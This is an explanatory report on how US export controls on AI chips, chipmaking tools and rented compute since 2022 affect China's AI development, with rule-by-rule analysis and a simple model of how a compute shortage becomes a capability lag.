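# China's AI development under US chip export controls: how far isolation limits frontier capability

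## Chips, computing power and the AI frontier

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the specialised chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, has revised the restrictions many times since, mostly to tighten them. In November 2026 it extended them to large-scale rental of such chips in data centres outside China. Can a country with strong researchers and ample electricity, but restricted access to chips, keep up with the most capable AI systems?

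China probably has enough AI researchers and electricity. Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at top AI conferences such as NeurIPS by 2022 (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, published by the Brookings Institution). China also added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80% of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but American developers are the ones warning of an energy bottleneck. Even so, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones.

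Frontier capability is what the most capable models can do at a given date. A follower's capability lag is how long its model takes to match a level of performance after a leading model reaches it. The lag may hold steady for years while both sides improve, or it may grow. A chip shortage could also impose a ceiling, a level of performance that a developer cannot pass while the shortage lasts. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring the lag more than once.

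### The developers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, publishes its methods in unusual detail. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did MiniMax, a smaller rival that makes language and video models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.

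Researchers compare these firms mainly with three American laboratories: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and whose parent company designs its own AI chips. Some comparisons also include Meta, which makes the Llama models, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Many of the Chinese firms release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whereas most of the top American models are available only as a paid service.

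American companies have far more money than their Chinese rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and together with Alphabet, Amazon and Meta it planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan lists this shortage of capital beside the export controls as a reason why Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, lack computing power, so some of the gap would exist even without the controls. He also doubts that the frontier is Beijing's first concern. He says Chinese policymakers care more about cheap, efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If he is right, China lags partly because its government has chosen other priorities.

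### What computing power is spent on

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment on AI models. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips of a stated type, often Nvidia's H100. The largest training run on record is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using estimates by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, puts it at about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10²⁶). An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% of that speed, a plausible rate for a real training run, the training would take 100,000 H100s roughly a year. Newer chips would finish sooner, but the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a stock of chips that is enough for one generation of models is soon too small for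 later ones.

The training run that produces a finished model is nonetheless a small part of R&D compute spending. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research budgets when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those budgets with the estimated cost of training the models that each company then released. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

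| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, a lower bound, without its video models, and Z.ai's budget covers only the computing services it bought from others. But OpenAI spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai, a difference much too large for such corrections to remove.

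A follower may not need to match the leaders' spending on experiments, because it can learn from them which ideas work. If so, it should devote a larger share of its compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

The rest goes to serving users, which engineers call inference. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to reports compiled by Epoch AI. Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests that inference also took the smaller share of its compute spending in 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with less than a third of it estimated to have gone to serving customers.

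AI developers use the same stock of chips to run experiments, train models and serve users. Some chips suit one job better than another, but a chip that is serving users cannot test a new training method at the same time. A developer with too few chips has to turn users away, run fewer experiments or train a smaller model. Outsiders who see only the finished model may not notice the first two. A Chinese company could have enough chips for one very large training run and still be far behind in the research that leads to the next one.

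How the chips are spread among companies matters too. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans, so national totals are the wrong measure. He thought China could assemble clusters as large as the biggest American ones of the time. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 gives the argument some support. Harithas expected concentrating chips to stop working once a single model required millions of them, and the leaders' budgets are moving in that direction. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put Anthropic's spending in the third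 quarter of 2026 alone at nearly $10 billion.

Better methods let laboratories do more with the same chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and on storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Chan considers this work more central to Chinese laboratories than to American ones, largely out of necessity. But American laboratories also pursue efficiency, and a method that both sides use raises the effective compute of both, so it narrows the gap only if Chinese laboratories gain more from it.

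### The supply chain of an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that AI models require. Most developers prefer chips designed by Nvidia, a Californian company, and the US government can directly block their sale to China. The main domestic alternative is the Ascend series, designed by the Chinese telecommunications group Huawei. Getting Ascend chips from design to use in data centres also depends on foreign inputs that can be withheld.

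Huawei's engineers first need electronic design automation, the software that simulates a circuit and translates it into instructions for a factory. American firms dominate this market, which gives Washington a second way to restrict chip design. Huawei has a programme to remove American components and software from its supply chain, but Harithas judged in the CSIS paper that design software would be harder to replace than Google's Android had been. Huawei could build its own phone system on open-source foundations, but it must develop design software almost from scratch.

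A foundry then fabricates the chip. The leading foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes Nvidia's processors. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's factories rely on American equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains the foreign direct product rule used to do this, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Foreign governments cannot order SMIC to stop supplying Huawei, but several can block sales of chipmaking machines to SMIC.

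The most important of those machines do lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon with light. ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features in fewer steps, and it has never sold one to China. SMIC uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which the controls restrict only in part. It splits a pattern into several overlaid exposures to print features finer than a DUV machine can print in one pass. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation of chips with this "multipatterning", but the technique sharply lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, and raises the cost of each chip. Chan regards the resulting lack of advanced fabrication capacity as China's main bottleneck in the near term.

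Factories also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. The main suppliers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Withholding these machines is harder, because much of the same equipment makes older chips that Washington does not mind China producing. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies to keep buying American equipment. Controls at this step depend heavily on the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, and China is paying its own toolmakers to supply replacements.

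An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle much of the time. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Huawei bought mostly from Samsung until Washington restricted such sales in December 2024. The restriction applies to the Korean firms because they manufacture with American equipment. China's hopes of a domestic supply rest largely on CXMT, its leading maker of ordinary working memory.

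Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Advanced AI chips usually use TSMC's method, CoWoS, which is hard for Huawei to use because a US order bars TSMC from making Huawei's designs. Chinese firms can package chips themselves, though the United States also restricts the advanced tools that make the vertical connections inside a stack of HBM.

Software is the remaining obstacle. Most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting and retesting code. This slows Huawei down even if Nvidia doesn't block anyone. Huawei has made its Ascend 950PR more compatible with CUDA to ease the change. It also compensates for weaker chips by wiring many of them into one machine, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which uses more electricity for the same work. China's abundant power helps with this, provided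 that SMIC can make the chips.

### Washington's reasons and Beijing's objection

The American government justifies the controls on security grounds. BIS's announcement of 7 October 2022, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), states that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. The legal text of BIS (2022) also cites "military-civil fusion", China's policy of developing civilian and military technology together.

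By 2026 the stated concern had widened to what AI models themselves can do. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that rented computing power could train and run models useful for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development. (The text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which American regulations now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.) BIS exempted systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users, because it said these pose no such threat. Its accompanying statement (BIS, 2026) gave a simpler purpose, which was to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

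Outside analysts describe a broader goal. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a long effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, civilian as well as military. Harithas, in the CSIS paper, described an attempt to push China back as far as possible while the United States races ahead. This broader goal needs a different test of success from the military one. An army can do a good deal with last year's model, so a lag of some months is weak evidence that the controls have kept AI out of weapons. If the policy is meant to preserve an American lead, the main things to measure are the size of the lag and whether it is growing or shrinking.

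Beijing rejects the security argument. After the November 2026 rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and called the measures "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Long-arm jurisdiction here means applying American law to dealings between China and other countries. The commerce ministry said the controls undermine market rules and the international trade order, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A similar question about the limits of "national security" arises in trade law, where Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the security exception, lets a state set aside its trade obligations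 to protect essential security interests.

### What isolation consists of

China's isolation has four parts, which took effect at different times and have different weaknesses. The first is the restriction on finished chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. This restriction's weakness is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to users or countries for which BIS gave no licence.

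Restrictions on chipmaking tools work more slowly because factories keep the machines they already have. The effect emerges over years, as advanced chips that China cannot make. These restrictions determine whether Chinese firms can replace the foreign chips they are no longer allowed to buy.

Rented compute was for years the largest gap in the export controls. A company can use a chip over a network without taking delivery of it, so a developer in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre supplies a significant volume of such compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.

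The fourth part is access to American models, which is restricted mostly by companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, while BIS has formally withdrawn an export control on model weights that it never enforced. Chinese developers stand to gain from access chiefly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. American laboratories have accused several of them of doing this on a large scale through disguised accounts. The open-weight models that OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have released are free for anyone in China to download, but American companies generally keep their strongest models closed.

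## The text of the controls: what has been barred since 2022

The controls on chips, tools and rental all amend the Export Administration Regulations, through which BIS governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Few are outright bans. BIS decides which goods, destinations and customers need a licence, and separately announces how it will treat applications. It refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", while exporters have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods, as it did in January 2026.

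The regulations mostly apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, rather than to China alone. The group includes Hong Kong along with the mainland, and the regulations usually add Macau. Since late 2023, most of the chip rules have also treated a company as Chinese, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

### October 2022 and October 2023: what counts as an AI chip

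The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Fast links matter because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. BIS evidently fitted both thresholds to Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s.

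Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 GB/s, so they needed no licence. Nvidia could sell them in China for about a year, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

The 2022 rule also required a licence to equip or service a Chinese factory that made logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or similarly advanced memory. It applied to American tools and American staff. It did not cover machines that foreign companies built with little American content, but the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own controls in 2023.

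BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, which ended sales of the H800. Total processing performance (TPP) became the main measure, and any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The speed excludes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the speeds in Nvidia's marketing. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip works twice as fast, so its TPP is the same.

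A developer could try to get round a limit on each chip by combining many small ones, so BIS added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Dense chips needed a licence if their TPP was at least 1,600. Less dense chips needed one if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

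Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, and has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, for a density of 2.9. But BIS had set no limit on memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350. Generating text requires a chip to reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can serve users. The H20 was therefore good for inference, despite being weak for training.

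The 2023 rule extended the controls to dozens of countries besides China, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia, from which chips might reach China. From 17 November 2023, it also required a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from others.

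### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, tools and foundries

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to what China would need to make its own AI chips. It added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list of controlled goods, with a limit of 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from little more than 100 square millimetres, which is more than three times the limit. The licence requirement applied to memory sold separately. Memory already mounted beside a processor counted as part of that processor, so each H20 could still enter China with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

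The same rule added new types of chipmaking equipment, clarified the controls on the software keys that unlock such equipment, and created new foreign direct product rules for many foreign-built machines. BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to impose similar controls. The amount of equipment Chinese factories could still buy therefore depended on Dutch and Japanese controls as well as American ones.

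The controls also had a gap at foreign foundries. In 2024 it emerged that processors TSMC had made for another Chinese design company had ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

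### The AI Diffusion Rule and the reversals of 2025

Days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the widest of all the controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies had generous exceptions, and embargoed countries faced refusal. Most others, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, would have received quotas of computing power. The quotas would have left these countries with less computing power to rent to Chinese companies, but also with less for everyone else there. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

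The Diffusion Rule took 18 months to replace. During that time its text stayed in the regulations, and exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied because the rule had rewritten several of them.

BIS can require a licence for a named product by writing to a company, without publishing a rule. It did this in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This closed the gap that the 2023 rule had left for chips with fast memory. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales, with the published thresholds still unchanged.

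The Entity List names companies, including Huawei and SMIC, that suppliers may not serve without a licence. Listed companies could buy through unlisted subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. About six weeks later, BIS suspended the change in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), as part of a trade truce with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, so listed companies can still buy through unlisted subsidiaries unless another control applies.

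### January 2026: the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster and larger memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence. BIS moved it, along with similar and weaker chips, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's published peak speeds, without sparsity, give these results:

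| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Against the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Under both |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Under both |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Under both |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Over both |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia changed only the memory, and it is well within the limits. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, which probably explains where BIS set the TPP limit. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, exceeds both limits.

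A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so a buyer allowed enough H200s could match any number of B200s, but would need more electricity and networking. The number of chips therefore matters as much as the performance limit on each one. BIS set no fixed cap on that number, but an exporter must certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users. A US-headquartered laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

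The rule also covers renting out the chips. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are based in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. These conditions apply only to chips sold under the new policy, so a data centre in Malaysia that had bought its chips without needing a licence did not have to report its remote users.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

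### May 2026: subsidiaries abroad

By the spring of 2026 some exporters believed or hoped that the abandonment of the Diffusion Rule had freed them to sell to Chinese subsidiaries in third countries. On 31 May BIS (2026) issued guidance saying it had not. The restriction on these sales dated from November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule, and the promise not to enforce the later rule did not cover it. Lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) regarded the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction, but Beijing criticised it.

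The guidance did not stop legitimate data-centre operators from using chips they already had or renting chips out. Renting was still allowed because BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything the regulations covered, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At the time, few people thought of rented computing as a route to a strategic technology. By 2026, the advice meant that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could rent thousands of H100s from a Malaysian company without a licence, though it needed one to buy a single chip.

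By August 2026, BIS was reviewing Chinese developers' legal rental of Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, connected the review to the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had drawn attention to the practice.

### November 2026: remote access

The interim final rule on remote access took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026. Earlier dates in press reports come from the BIS announcement, dated 15 November, and the public display of the text the next day. An interim final rule is binding before the agency collects comments, and the comment period for this one runs until 19 January 2027.

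BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal that had just led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to step down. Huang was back in the post by early December.

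BIS attached the new requirement to the movement and use of the chip itself, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will give a Chinese company access to a significant volume of computing power, directly or through an intermediary. "Knowledge" here includes awareness that such access is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

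A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts supplying computing power on that scale to Chinese companies, because the regulations treat a new use within the same foreign country as a "transfer", which BIS can license. The rule also covers chips that have been built into foreign servers. BIS normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

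The restrictions cover data centres outside the United States, "wherever located", that serve companies from countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described them much more narrowly, as applying to data centres in those countries. The 90-day transition is for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the restrictions were published, not for companies with pending or continuing chip sales, as Johnson reported. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". A separate provision gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

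BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial a Chinese subsidiary faces if it tries to buy chips abroad, even though renting them can serve the same purpose. The exemption for commercial recommender systems is another weakness, because the chips that rank videos for a social media company can also train a language model. The exemption therefore works only if operators know what their customers are running.

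Under a separate requirement in the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for US approval. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document, but for these five countries the new requirement does part of what that rule would have done, without quotas.

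The changes for foundries address Chinese chip design outside China. A foundry or packaging company must still presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or the designer's parent, is in a country where AI chip imports require a US export licence. The likely target is a Chinese company that orders processors from a foreign foundry through a design firm in a country such as Singapore. Designers in the five countries will also find the presumption harder to overcome, even if they have no connection to China.

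One large gap remains, because the rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad but not chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags*, written by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That threshold equals about 758 H100s (at 15,824 TPP each), 758 H200s or 333 B200s. It limits how much hardware a customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can keep it.

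Suppose that a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s and runs them for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, a good but achievable rate. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the total is:

750 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 70% of the computation in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the main phase of its training, which took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer could finish an equivalent run in a little over four months without anyone needing a licence. But DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and leading developers have since moved far beyond it. The same 750 chips would need about a century for the 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations that went into GPT-6 Astra. Under the threshold, a developer can therefore train a model of 2024's standard and do a good deal of research, but can't train a model at the 2026 frontier.

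Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. It does not appear to cover a customer's total rentals from unconnected operators. If so, a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten such operators, 7,000 in total, without a licence. Joining the sites for a single training run would probably make them linked data centres and take the total over the threshold, but the developer could run separate experiments at each site without linking them. Experiments account for much more of a developer's research computing than final training runs do.

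The rule is less clear for a data centre with several Chinese customers. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "companies", but its list of changes refers to access for "an entity". Among the law firms, Morrison Foerster uses the plural and Wiley the singular. If operators must add up their Chinese customers' computing power, a data centre with eight tenants using 100 H100s each needs a licence. If they count each customer separately, the same data centre could host any number of Chinese companies just under the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the counting method in their comments to BIS. Until BIS settles the question, a cautious operator will probably count its Chinese customers together.

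### Bills in Congress

The November rule rests on BIS's authority over exports and transfers, which Congress wrote with physical goods and technology in mind. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over foreign access to controlled chips through a network. This would give the rental controls a stronger legal basis and could let BIS address data centres inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it still needed Senate approval. The MATCH Act would press allied governments to make their restrictions on chipmaking tools as strict as the American ones, which would narrow the gap left by the December 2024 exemptions.

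On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still described both as forthcoming legislation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

### Rules on paper and rules in force

These texts are good evidence of what Washington wanted to restrict and which transactions carry legal risk, but much weaker evidence of how many chips Chinese companies have had to do without. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months and BIS never enforced it, whereas a letter to one company stopped sales of the H20. BIS does not normally publish its decisions on individual licences, so "case-by-case review" could mean approval for most applicants or for hardly any. Data centres with large Chinese customers will learn which of these it means by 17 February 2027.

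## Theory: how a shortage of computing power becomes a lag in capability

A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips falls behind, but not in proportion to the shortage. The size of the lag depends on how performance responds to compute, how quickly methods improve, and how fast the leader advances.

### From compute to performance

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. They score the model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, and researchers call this relationship a scaling law. A simple version is:

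loss = E + k / C^α

Here C is training compute, k is a constant, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α determines how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured α at 0.093 in small models. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the removable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left. Returns diminish, but predictably enough for developers to plan around them.

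Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the first widely used scaling laws for language models with colleagues in 2020. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He warns that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train the model by rewarding good results on tasks.

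Better methods shift the curve by reducing the compute needed to reach a given loss. A method that halves the compute needed doubles a developer's effective compute without the developer buying more chips. Because effective compute is the product of physical compute and the efficiency of methods, a developer with fewer chips is in a position equivalent to the leader's at an earlier date, and the lag can be expressed in months.

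### Deriving the lag

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and that the follower always has 1/R of it. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. Since it also grows by a factor of g a year, this takes the number of years for which g^years = R. Taking logarithms gives:

lag in years = ln R / ln g

If chips contribute a factor of 4 and methods a factor of 3, g is 12. A follower with a fifth of the leader's effective compute is then about 8 months behind, one with a tenth about 11 months, and one with a twentieth about 14. Each doubling of R adds about three months, so if R doubled every year, the lag would grow by about three months a year.

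Current growth is probably faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The contribution of methods is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes better training data as well as better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of an older and widely used figure of threefold. Combining each of these with fivefold growth in compute gives:

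| Yearly gain from methods | g | Lag if R = 5 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 20 | Added by each doubling of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 3.6 months |
| 3× | 15 | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months | 3.1 months |
| 10× | 50 | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months | 2.1 months |
| 50× | 250 | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months | 1.5 months |

The same gap in capability is a shorter lag when progress is faster, so measuring the gap only in months can mislead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A follower 7 points behind is 6 months behind at the faster pace and 14 months behind at the slower one.

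R is also hard to estimate. Harithas's projection for CSIS gave the United States 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3, but it counted weak and strong chips equally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adjusts for performance and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at that date. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes chips that Chinese companies rent and puts their share at about an eighth. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share at 77%. If that share is still roughly three-quarters, R is about 15 counting only the chips that Chinese companies own, and about 6 including those they rent.

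Those two values imply a lag of about 5.5 to 8 months if g is 50, or 8 to 12 months if g is 15. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, an error of a factor of two in R changes it by only two or three months. But these ratios compare countries, and the gap between the best models depends on how much computing power the leading developer on each side can use.

### A steady lag, a widening lag and a ceiling

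The claim that export controls hold China back can mean three different things, and people who agree on one often disagree on the others.

If R stays the same, the controls impose a fixed lag. R stays the same only if Chinese developers' effective compute grows as fast as American developers', through any mix of chips and methods. With a fixed lag of under two years, the best Chinese models of 2030 would be better than the best American models of 2028.

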